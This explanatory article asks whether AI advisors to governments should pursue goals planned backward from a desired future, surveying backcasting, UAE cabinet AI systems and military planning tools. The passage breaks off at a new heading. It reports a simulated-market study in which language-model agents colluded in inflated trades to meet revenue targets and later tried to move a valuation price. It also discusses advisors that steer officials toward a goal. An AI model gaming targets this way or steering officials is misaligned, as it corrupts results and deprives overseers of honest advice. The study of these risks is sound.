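# Should AI advisors to governments be allowed to pursue goals planned backward from a desired future?

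## What backcasting is, and what it means for an AI advisor to pursue a goal

Backcasting is planning that starts from a desired future and works backward to the steps needed to reach it. This desired future is called the end state. Planners use backcasting mostly for problems that take decades to solve, such as replacing a country's energy supply, where present trends lead to an outcome they do not want.

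An AI system that advises a government can plan backward from a desired future much as a consultant would. It can also keep that future as a goal and shape its advice toward it for years, replanning whenever circumstances change. Whether governments should allow this is partly a new question about AI and partly the old backcasting question of who gets to describe the desired future.

### From forecasting to backcasting

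A forecaster asks what will happen, the writer of an exploratory scenario asks what could happen, and a backcaster asks how to reach a particular target. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) sorts studies of the future by these questions and classes backcasting as normative, because it starts with a judgment about what is worth reaching.

Relying on forecasts alone is a problem because people's decisions help shape the future being forecast. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, point out that deliberate choices can bring about a future that past and present conditions make unlikely. A projection of trends will tend to miss such a future.

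The method grew out of an argument about American energy. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, compared two fifty-year paths. The country was using about 75 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy a year, and most official projections for 2000 ran from 130 to 170. Planners proposed to meet that demand with coal mines, reactors and large power stations, while subsidies and regulation held energy prices down so that growth could continue. Lovins called this "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy". He started the other path from its end point, an economy that would get virtually all its energy from renewable sources in 2025. On that path, the country would use about 95 quadrillion units in 2000. Lovins then asked when each step had to happen. Some had to happen soon,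 because money and infrastructure committed to the official path would gradually put the alternative out of reach.

Lovins offered the proportions as rough illustrations, and fossil fuels still supplied most American energy when 2025 ended. That doesn't settle whether the path was possible, since the country never committed to it. An advisor's backward plan is harder to judge than a forecast, which people can score when its date arrives, because they have no such clear test if nobody followed the plan or many people changed it along the way.

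John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and presented it as a way of analysing policy by setting goals first and then determining how to meet them. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended it to environment and development problems at the national level, over spans of 20 to 100 years. Robinson wrote there that the concern is "how desirable futures can be attained", whether or not they are likely. The futures do have to be possible, and in a passage reproduced by The Cynefin Co, Robinson says that one purpose of working backward is to determine "the physical feasibility of that future". *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) still characterises backcasting as putting desirability ahead of feasibility.

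### The steps, in one Danish region

Robinson's procedure had six steps, and later authors have proposed other lists. Wilson and colleagues reduce the steps to four: frame the problem, describe the desired future, trace the paths that connect it to the present, and identify the policies that would begin one of those paths.

Damsø and colleagues worked through a version of this for the Region of Zealand, 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark. Their end state was a region that in 2050 runs entirely on renewable energy produced locally. They next mapped the present, using 2008 as the base year, when demand was 96 petajoules (a petajoule is about 278 million kilowatt-hours). Then they tested whether the end state was possible. On existing trends, demand would nearly double to 187 petajoules by 2050, but local renewable sources could supply at most 129. Efficiency measures could bring demand down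 to 75 petajoules, well within that limit. Reasoning from the end state therefore showed that the region could reach its goal only if it saved energy.

Next, they designed the energy system of 2050. They assigned wind power to electricity use, manure to biogas plants, and municipal waste to incinerators, and only then decided how to use flexible resources, such as energy crops. They still had to outline how the present system could turn into that one.

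The calculation includes a forecast (the 187 petajoules), so backcasting still requires prediction. It also includes value judgments beyond the choice of the main goal. The 129 petajoules figure is based on the region importing no biomass and keeping food production at its current level, and a different choice on either would change it. The term "working backward" is also used loosely. According to Wilson and colleagues, some planners reason from the future to the present, while others sketch a path forward with the end point in mind. A computer can make its own kinds of mistakes at this step.

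The last step, choosing policies for the present, is the weakest. A minister cannot work out from a picture of 2050 what to put in next year's bill, and Wilson and colleagues observe that backcasting often connects only weakly to current policy. They propose treating this step as an ordinary decision, in which officials write down their objectives, devise several policies that might serve them, and compare the policies against the objectives. They also note that backcasting has no procedure for dealing with uncertainty, even though uncertainty is the reason for using it.

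### Who describes the desired future

In the early energy studies, experts described the end state, and the analysis worked backward from it. Robinson later proposed a "second generation" of backcasting, in which the desired future emerges from discussion with the people who would have to live in it.

A five-year trial ending in 2004 took place in the Georgia Basin, the region around Vancouver. *Sustainability as a Problem of Design* (Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues, 2006) describes workshops in which participants used QUEST, a game-like computer model, to build scenarios for the next forty years. Participants picked the global scenario they thought most likely, since a region cannot control the world economy. For local matters such as transport, housing density, forestry, taxes and diet, they picked what they preferred. The model then showed them the consequences, and they could revise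 their choices. Participants therefore arrived at an end state through the exercise, whereas Lovins had started with one.

One series of fourteen workshops drew 188 people, and about 18,000, mostly schoolchildren, played a version at a science museum. The project also ran into a difficulty that will matter for AI advisors. Robinson and colleagues found that academic modellers reflexively try to improve a model by making it predict how people will behave. But the purpose of QUEST was to leave those decisions to users, so that they could explore futures that were unlikely but still worth wanting. Each behaviour the model predicted was one that participants could no longer choose. Even in this open version, users could choose only from the options in the software, although local partners had helped to select them.

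Organisers easily slip back into the older version. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop at the research organisation RAND. Twelve participants, including two former members of Congress, worked backward from two pictures of human flourishing in 2045 that the organisers had supplied. One lesson the organisers drew was to start next time with scenarios that the participants write.

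Governments that teach backcasting to their officials mostly treat choosing the future as a separate, earlier step. The UK government's *The Futures Toolkit* lists backcasting under "Now what do we do?", after the tools for scanning trends and building scenarios. In its worksheet, *Backcasting*, small groups build a timeline from the preferred future back to the present by asking what needed to happen, then what had to happen before that, and so on. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises officials to explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise first, because otherwise the desired future may simply be a projection of today. It also warns that people can have optimism bias even when they work backward, and that backcasting does not support divergent or creative thinking.

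The second warning deserves more than one line, because someone working out how to reach a goal is not asking whether to pursue it, and none of the backward steps involves returning to that question. Human planners can still stop and ask it. Whether an AI advisor would do so depends on how its developers built it and what the government told it to do. An official futures primer for training Australian public servants already covers backcasting, bias and generative AI in one volume (APS Reform, 2024).

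### What kind of system gives the advice

Most current AI advisors run on a large language model, an AI system that produces and analyses language. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Then they train it by reward. The model produces many answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

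Training of this kind strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can score well without doing what they want. If the reward comes from officials' ratings, the model may learn to give sound advice, or it may learn to give advice that officials enjoy reading. What the model learns also depends on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the effects of an action count. Training directly credits an answer for its effect on what the official decides next spring if the score reflects a whole year of results, but not if it reflects only the answer itself.

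A language model on its own retains no information from one conversation to the next. Developers can store notes and feed them back in, and they can add standing instructions as text placed before the user's input. A paragraph of instructions and a file of progress notes may therefore be enough for an AI advisor to hold a goal, even if it has nothing like a wish. Reward training can also produce a lasting tendency toward an outcome that nobody wrote down, which is harder to find and remove than written instructions.

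### Three roles for an AI advisor

Suppose an energy ministry asks how the country can heat all its homes without fossil fuels by 2045.

The system may produce a one-off backward plan. If a gas boiler lasts fifteen years, sales have to stop by 2030 to meet the 2045 target. Enough heat-pump installers have to finish training before then, so the next budget has to include money for their training. The exchange ends once the ministry has the plan. When another official asks in the spring whether to subsidise new gas boilers for rural pensioners, the system weighs the costs and benefits of that proposal without considering the 2045 target, unless the official mentions it.

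The ministry may instead set up the advisor to keep the 2045 end state as a standing goal across many exchanges. Asked the same question about rural pensioners, the advisor now recommends against the subsidy, or suggests a grant for heat pumps instead, because boilers installed now would still be running in the early 2040s. When gas prices fall or a court holds up a power line, it revises its plan without waiting for a request. A ministry might want this because governments readily lose track of targets four elections away. But it also gives the advisor a stake, in a functional sense, in what officials do next, since some answers, and some ways of ordering the options or describing the risks, bring the end state closer than others. The advisor begins to steer officials when it goes beyond informing their choice and influences what they believe, want or do because this helps to reach the goal.

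An advisor could also choose or revise the end state itself. Suppose that after two years it calculates that the 2045 target will cost twice the original estimate. If the advisor has a standing goal that belongs to the ministry, it reports the problem and the ministry decides. An advisor with authority over the end state could move the date to 2055, or replace the target with the cheapest possible heat for poor households, and plan toward that from then on. Either change might be defensible. Second-generation backcasting exists to let participants revise their desired futures once they have seen the consequences, and in the Georgia Basin the residents made those revisions themselves.

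An AI advisor pursues a goal, in the sense relevant to whether governments should permit it, when it holds the end state as a standing goal. One test is to leave the target out of a request and check whether the advice still favors it. Giving the advisor authority to choose the end state is more serious, because it directly affects human agency in strategy, meaning the continuing ability of officials and citizens to choose, question, change and abandon both the end state and the path. The boundary between pursuing an end state and choosing one is not sharp. If a ministry's goal is "affordable clean heat", somebody has to decide what counts as affordable, and an advisor that decides this without asking has chosen part of the end state.

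None of these roles requires the system to operate a power station or sign an order. The Region of Zealand had no significant formal authority over energy planning either, and Damsø and colleagues expected their plan to take effect, if at all, through municipalities, utilities and state agencies. An advisor that only produces text likewise acts through its readers, who may turn its advice into a line in a budget or a clause in a bill. Each decision they make changes the situation that the next question is about. The advisor's influence depends on reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow its recommendation without independent judgment. A human advisor with a favourite project usually influences one minister. If a government uses one AI system across its departments, as the United Arab Emirates has set out to do, the same bias could affect the advice that thousands of officials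 receive at the same time.

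## AI systems that governments use for strategy

### An AI member of the UAE Cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced that an AI system would advise the government. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the board of every federal entity and government company in January 2026. Its task is to analyse these bodies' decisions in real time and give technical advice. The announcement doesn't specify which documents it reads. The National's *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025) explains that the system sits on the boards as a non-voting member, so the directors still decide.

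How well the system works is unknown. The newsletter Middle East AI News called an earlier trial in Cabinet meetings successful, but that could mean only that ministers liked the system. There is little documentation even of its start. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of the boards. But the Cabinet's account of a meeting in January 2026, the month the system was due to start, lists the government's AI milestones without mentioning the system.

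Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements* describes national visions with target dates. The UAE Centennial 2071 plan, launched in 2017, sets out what the country should be on its hundredth birthday, and "We Are the UAE 2031" is the first ten-year agenda for getting there. Either could serve as an end state for an AI advisor, but none of the official statements gives the National AI System the job of pursuing one. The nearest link is in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, which places the country's AI Strategy 2031 under the Centennial vision, but that is a strategy for adopting AI rather than a goal for an AI system to pursue. When Sheikh Mohammed announced the new Cabinet member, he spoke of preparing "for the coming decades" without naming an end state.

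In April 2026 the Cabinet set out to move half of government sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions without a person prompting each one. Sheikh Mohammed called AI "our government executive partner" and said that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted it. A minister who repeatedly disregards the AI's advice might therefore worry about looking slow. The same month, the council that reviews strategies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*).

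In September the Cabinet approved a second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which officials have described in more detail. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse policies, legislation and strategies, among other things, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before the Cabinet, compare the subject with practice abroad and the UAE's national priorities, and make recommendations from an approved set of inputs and sources. They also connect new subjects to relevant past Cabinet decisions (tbreak, 2026) and monitor around the clock whether ministries carry decisions out. Officials have not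 explained whether the Cabinet AI Advisor replaces the National AI System, forms part of it or runs beside it.

Emirati experts quoted in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) stress that the new AI advisor does not take over the human role in decisions. Sami Abdelnour, an AI specialist interviewed for 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), adds that people remain responsible for checking the inputs, weighing the political and ethical side, and answering for the result. In September, however, the UAE Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from agentic AI, including the advisor. The official account mentions a "governed framework" but not how much of the issuing the AI does. This matters because an advisor that drafts a decision has more influence over it than one that comments on a draft.

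Most of this work runs forward from a proposal to its consequences, as an impact assessment does, so it isn't backcasting. The Cabinet AI Advisor comes closer to holding a standing goal because it compares every subject with the national priorities, whether or not a minister mentions them, and keeps monitoring after the decision. If one of those priorities is a target with a deadline, the advisor could well favor that target even when answering a question that doesn't mention it, which is the test for a standing goal. Abdelnour suggests that one of the assistants could check how well a policy fits the aim of climate neutrality. But the "national priorities" may be only a loose list of themes, and no official has described the advisor revising a plan when circumstances change.

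Mohammed Al Ketbi, one of the experts in Al Bayan, describes something close to a standing goal. He says agentic AI can analyse a goal, divide it into tasks, monitor developments and determine when further action may be necessary, which narrows the gap between what a government decides and what it achieves. But he is talking about what agentic AI can do in general, so the passage is not a specification of the Cabinet's system.

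The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a similar arrangement. In September 2026 its Executive Council used an agentic AI platform in a meeting for the first time. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". The council approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy that day, but the quoted phrase doesn't show whether the platform affected the approval.

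The UAE's federal Cabinet approved a full agentic AI strategy on 25 November 2026. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports targets that include cutting the time needed to develop strategies by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of government output by 90%. The article gives no baseline for the 90% figure, and the quality of a strategy has no obvious unit of measurement. Middle East AI News describes a related track that brings AI into policy formulation and strategic foresight under the principle "human leads, AI enables".

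### Military plans that start from an end state

A military planner would find backcasting familiar. In US doctrine, the commander defines an end state, the set of conditions that must hold for an operation to count as a success. Staff officers derive objectives from the end state, then the tasks that would achieve each objective. They develop several ways of carrying out the mission, called courses of action. They play each one through against a simulated enemy and compare them before the commander picks one. They often build the timetable in reverse too. If a brigade has to hold a river crossing at dawn on Friday, its fuel must arrive on Thursday, so the convoy must leave on Wednesday.

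In this procedure, people choose the end state first and the course of action last. The US military is now trying out AI for the steps in between.

Thunderforge is the US military's most ambitious project to use AI for strategy. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Scale AI supplies AI agents, Anduril a software platform and Microsoft a large language model. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted technology that takes in large volumes of planning information, finds patterns in it, and drafts operations plans and orders. It also wanted automated wargames that compare the advantages, disadvantages and risks of different courses of action. The first users are the headquarters responsible for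 the Indo-Pacific and for Europe, and the first planned uses are developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment.

Those uses extend well beyond a single battle. A campaign plan can cover years of exercises, basing and deterrence, and the allocation of ships and munitions across an ocean determines which later plans are possible. The commander still chooses among the options, but if the same software drafts them, simulates them and writes the comparison, an error in the simulation can make a good option look bad in the comparison, which is all the commander would see.

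Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes Thunderforge shortly before an early trial in May 2025, during the annual exercise Pacific Sentry. Bob Stephenson, the Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, said the command was using a language model to assess courses of action. He said the command eventually wanted the model to help with understanding "what's going on in the fight, how we're doing". Stephenson's interview therefore covers plans but no results from the trial.

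If used as Stephenson described in 2025, Thunderforge would help staff plan backward from a mission they supply, and its task would end once the plan was made. The later ambition is a system that tracks a campaign against its end state and proposes changes as the fighting develops. Such a system would have a standing goal, though a commander would have set that goal and could withdraw it.

The US Army's COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action") works on a smaller scale. The Army Research Laboratory built it as an experimental platform and took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Officers give it their intent, and it combines generative AI with military doctrine to produce options for them to compare. The laboratory hopes to shorten planning from days or hours to seconds, but its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate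 battlefield planning* (2026) includes no measured time savings and no comparison with plans made by an unaided staff. COA-GPT also fits the first role, producing a plan on request.

The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, calls communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team a major scientific hurdle, and this problem is more relevant to backcasting. As part of its answer, the laboratory lets leaders draw on a shared map. An army has unusually strict habits for writing down what it wants, with standard formats and a shared vocabulary, yet its researchers still find it difficult to convey intent to machines after more than four years on the project. A ministry that asks for "affordable clean heat" gives a much vaguer instruction.

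The best-known evidence that such tools achieve anything comes from military targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines data from many sources for commanders. With it, a team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Commands around the world have since adopted such systems.

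Targeting, however, comes late in the chain that leads from an end state to an action. A staff could process targets a hundred times more efficiently whether its strategy was good or bad. CSET's two case studies cover slightly earlier steps, the resupply of ammunition and the 72-hour cycle in which air staffs plan each day's flights. CSET estimates that AI tools could make both faster and more flexible with fewer people, but adds that the tools would bring new risks in both cases.

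The case studies also show that much of the data any strategic advisor would need is held by individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. Getting this data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. An advisor that plans backward from an end state still needs information about the present, such as how much ammunition the government has, and a government can't supply that information if its own headquarters doesn't have it.

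### A proposal for the White House

The National Security Council coordinates foreign and defence policy for the US president. During the handover from the Biden to the Trump administration, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington proposed that the council use language models. Their paper, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, called for the outgoing and incoming teams to archive decision memos and summaries of conclusions from past meetings, then tune a model on them. Staff would add new intelligence estimates. The model would summarise earlier debates, draft questions for the departments and help produce a menu of options. The council would keep its experts, and officials would still make the decisions.

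Jensen and Macias give Ukraine as an example. The new team could quickly review the Biden administration's worries about escalation and develop options that would let Kyiv "negotiate from a position of strength". This is again the first role, because people have chosen the end state and the model looks for ways to reach it. The training material raises a harder question, because decision memos record what an administration wanted as well as what it knew. A model tuned on them might learn to exclude options that the previous president had ruled out, and so carry one government's aims into the advice it gives the next without anyone having set a goal. Jensen and Macias don't discuss this. They do propose using the models to generate scenarios and stress-test the foreign policy agenda, which might reveal some inherited assumptions, provided that the same model does not also write the tests.

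### Foresight offices and their use of AI

Civilian governments have brought AI into strategy with less publicity, through small teams that do strategic foresight. These teams explore several possible futures to inform present decisions, and they do much of the work that comes before planning backward from a desired future.

*Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, reports on an Australian state government's pilot of large language models for strategy work. The project followed a design science approach, meaning that the researchers learned by building a tool and refining it. The models helped to generate scenarios, process data more efficiently and support people's decisions. The researchers also found that experts had to validate and oversee the output, and that officials' trust depended on involving them and being open about the process.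 The gains they highlight are in preparing material for a strategy and do not show whether the state then chose a different strategy.

In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 167 foresight experts from government, business, universities and civil society in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Of these users, 69% used it to analyse or cluster trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues. The questionnaire's list of uses did not include backcasting, so the survey doesn't show how many practitioners plan backward with AI. All the respondents came from three professional networks, one of them run by the Dubai Future Foundation, and members of such networks are probably more interested in new methods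 than the average official.

The white paper describes three levels of AI use. Most practitioners use AI to gather and summarise material, which reportedly speeds up their work by about 10 to 15%. Others use it to suggest ideas and challenge their own. A very small number have built AI into the whole process, in some cases with agents. The World Economic Forum's later summary, *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us*, describes such agents as continuously collecting and analysing information. One respondent's organisation had a platform for the "persistent, autonomous reconnaissance of global supply chains". Such a tool keeps working between requests, as an advisor with a standing goal would, but its continuing work is monitoring, and nothing in the description suggests that it prefers one future to another.

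Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% rated it essential or highly useful and 47% moderately useful. Among those who had not, the figures were 16% and 33%. The white paper infers that experience makes people think better of AI. It may, but people who expected AI to help were also more likely to try it, and one survey cannot separate the two explanations. In government, 53% of respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector.

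The most common doubt, raised by 30%, was that AI output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Respondents also complained that AI draws on existing knowledge and therefore struggles with unlikely events and possible disruptions. This is a serious complaint for backcasting, which is meant to reach futures that past trends make improbable. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so some of these criticisms are probably out of date. Better models don't solve other problems. Only 27% of those using AI (about 30 people) said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it, and public servants reported that confidentiality rules kept them from using AI on sensitive documents. An AI advisor without access to those documents has to plan from public information about the present.

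The fair comparison for these tools is with how governments make policy now, which is where *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) begins. Laura Gilbert, a former director of data science at 10 Downing Street, recalls seeing four men from the same school make policy there overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. Her main example is a reform of probation in England and Wales that began in 2014. Without a pilot, the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies partly by results. But reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences by each reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another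 £467 million.

In Gilbert's view, failures like the probation reform nearly always happen because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws, especially of the people who had to deliver the policy. That is a reason to want an advisor that asks awkward questions every time, including when Downing Street is making decisions late at night. The reform had a sensible end state, fewer people returning to crime, but the steps toward it and the proxy used to measure progress were flawed. An AI advisor with that end state as a standing goal, relying on the same late and ambiguous figures, could have pursued it just as badly.

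### The missing evaluations

None of these accounts shows that AI advice changed a government's strategy or affected how well one worked. The numbers that agencies report or promise are mostly about time and staff. Simulated crises can show how a model behaves, but not what a real cabinet does with the model's recommendations.

These advisors are hard to evaluate partly because their results take so long to appear. If reoffending takes two years to measure, the results of pursuing a goal set for 2045 or 2071 will come too late to help anyone decide whether to keep the advisor. The UAE's National AI System was due to join board meetings less than a year ago. An evaluator could study decisions sooner by having ministers write down what they intend to do before they read the advice, then comparing this with the recommendation and with what they finally do. The government could also withhold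 the recommendation on a random selection of routine subjects and see whether the decisions differ.

The UAE has some of the necessary tools. Its Cabinet AI Advisor covers the subjects that come before the Cabinet and links them to past decisions, and 24.ae reports that the national framework of May 2026 provides for targets and indicators to measure results. But indicators that count how many processes use AI would not show how ministers use the advice, because a ministry could do well on all of them even if its ministers ignored the advisor or followed its advice without reading it.

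No agency or reporter in these accounts confirms that a government advisor has a standing goal. The Cabinet AI Advisor comes closest, because of its fixed reference to national priorities and its continuous follow-up. To confirm that it has one, someone would have to read its standing instructions and stored notes, then ask it questions that don't mention the goal. The UAE treats Cabinet business as confidential, and much military planning is classified, so outsiders are unlikely to get that chance. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no such advisor exists. A government could give a standing goal to a system it already runs without having to announce it.

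## Who sets the desired future, and what the AI adds to it

Somebody has to write down a standing goal before an AI advisor can pursue it. Politicians mostly state broad aims, such as good work for everyone or a secure country, but a system can't calculate whether a plan delivers "good work". Officials therefore choose something they can count and set a threshold and a date. A civil servant or contractor then turns this target into a paragraph of instructions for the system. Different people usually take these steps, and only the politician has to face voters.

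### From a political aim to a target

A government might want everyone who wants a job to have one. Its labour ministry might choose the unemployment rate as the measure and set a target of below 4% by 2030. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work, so the rate leaves out many people without jobs.

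Suppose the labour force is 100 people, of whom 94 work and 6 are looking for work, so unemployment is 6%. If three of the six find jobs, the rate falls to 3% and the ministry meets its target. If three give up looking instead, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labour force. That leaves 3 unemployed in a labour force of 97, or about 3.1%, so the ministry meets its target without one new job. Creating jobs depends on employers hiring, but a government can fairly easily get people to stop looking by making benefits more tedious to claim or nudging people into early retirement.

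Turning "everyone who wants a job" into an unemployment rate changed its meaning, because the rate leaves out people who have given up looking but may still want a job. Experienced officials would probably notice this, and so would a current language model if asked. But noticing helps only if it changes how the system ranks plans. A system that ranks them by the expected unemployment rate scores the two routes almost equally, and ranks the second higher once it counts the cost.

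People choose a proxy because it usually agrees with the aim across ordinary plans. The two disagree on unusual plans. A planner that considers five options may never encounter one of these, but a planner that searches thousands will encounter many, and it picks the plan with the best score. As a rough illustration, suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan is then error. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, the share is four-fifths. In this mild case a longer search still finds better plans, though they fall further short of their scores. The unemployment case is worse because the error isn't random. Plans that exploit the gap between the proxy and the aim are cheaper than plans that create jobs, so a thorough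 search for the cheapest plan tends to select one of them.

The ministry could switch to the share of all adults in work, which doesn't improve when people stop looking. A plan could then raise that share by splitting full-time jobs into part-time ones, since the international definition counts anyone who did at least an hour's paid work in the week as employed. Second-generation backcasting gives residents a say in the end state, but they would also need a say in how it is measured.

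AI agents already find such routes in simulated markets. For *CoffeeBench* (2026), researchers at Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA had language models run six firms in a coffee supply chain. When the agents were told to maximise net income, the researchers saw no misconduct. They then gave two rival roasting firms a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told the agents that only revenue counted and that they would be replaced if they missed the target. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other roasted coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, they traded 30 kilograms each way at about 60 times the market price, and each booked $30,000 of revenue.

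When the researchers changed the target to net income, the agents found a similar trade that exploited the way the accounts valued unsold stock. The researchers then revalued the stock at the end to prevent this. The trades became rare, but the two agents began trying to influence the market price used in the revaluation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same targets, never accepted an inflated trade. Adding a single sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud also stopped GPT-6 Astra from making such trades.

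That fix is encouragingly simple, but it works partly because fraud is already recognized as something to forbid. Discouraging people from looking for work is legal, and a ministry would have to think of that tactic before it could forbid it.

### Preferences that come with the model

Even a well-worded target leaves much open, such as how to weigh a risk to a few people against a saving for many. The model fills these gaps with tendencies it acquired in training. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements asks how far an organisation can shift these tendencies. The title refers to the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce once its vendor has trained it toward values such as safety and honesty. An organisation that buys the system can rewrite its instructions but can't redo the training. In Park's account, it can therefore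 change the advice within that range but can't widen the range.

In this theory, whether an instruction can change a model's recommendation depends partly on how firmly the model already favours it. Suppose the model is asked the same question many times and recommends option B in a share p of its answers. Park measures how far a change of wording shifts the answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For B to lose its majority, its share must fall from p to below one half, which takes a shift of at least ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))). This minimum is 0.51 if the model recommends B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the vendor's training permits only a smaller shift, no instruction will change the recommendation.

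Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. Each offered a choice between an option in line with typical vendor values and a defensible commercial alternative. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor. Park put each dilemma to four small models 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when the majority of answers moved to the commercial option. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one from before and one from after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

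| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the vendor-style option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before assistant training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after assistant training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with a stake in a company's decision. Before the assistant training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. The model still weighted the groups about as unequally as before, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A buyer would have to measure the model's priorities to know which set it had.

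Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the experiments don't establish that. They applied pressure in only a line or two of text, whereas a ministry could supply pages on its legal duties and priorities. The untrained Llama's even split may also be partly noise from a small model that hasn't learned to answer questions, which would make it easier to reverse. Some rigidity is also welcome, since an advisor that keeps recommending a halt to contaminated production is arguably doing its job. The difference between vendors is the most relevant finding for government. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's advice in 7 of 9 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 1 of 9, so a ministry that chooses its supplier on price is also affecting the advice it will get.

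*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) uses principal–agent theory, the economics of delegating work to someone with different information and incentives, to describe the relationship between politicians and AI models. A politician choosing among competing models can't easily see each one's biases.

Asking the models about their politics doesn't reveal those biases reliably. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and all of them came out left of the centre of parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models the official booklets for 48 referendums. Of the eight that answered often enough to analyse, five agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and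 conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that rejects most proposals, whatever their politics, would be poorly suited to backcasting. Mistral's model was also consistent across the four national languages only half the time, so a minister might get different advice in French and in German. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority in 47 of the 48 votes, though its training data may have included some of the results.

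Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, found that models also show a bias when advising on business strategy. The models mostly recommended fashionable strategies whatever the company's circumstances. For example, they favored long-term strategies over short-term ones. A ministry planning for 2045 might like a preference for the long term, but it would also affect advice on getting through next winter.

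### Whether the advisor keeps its goal

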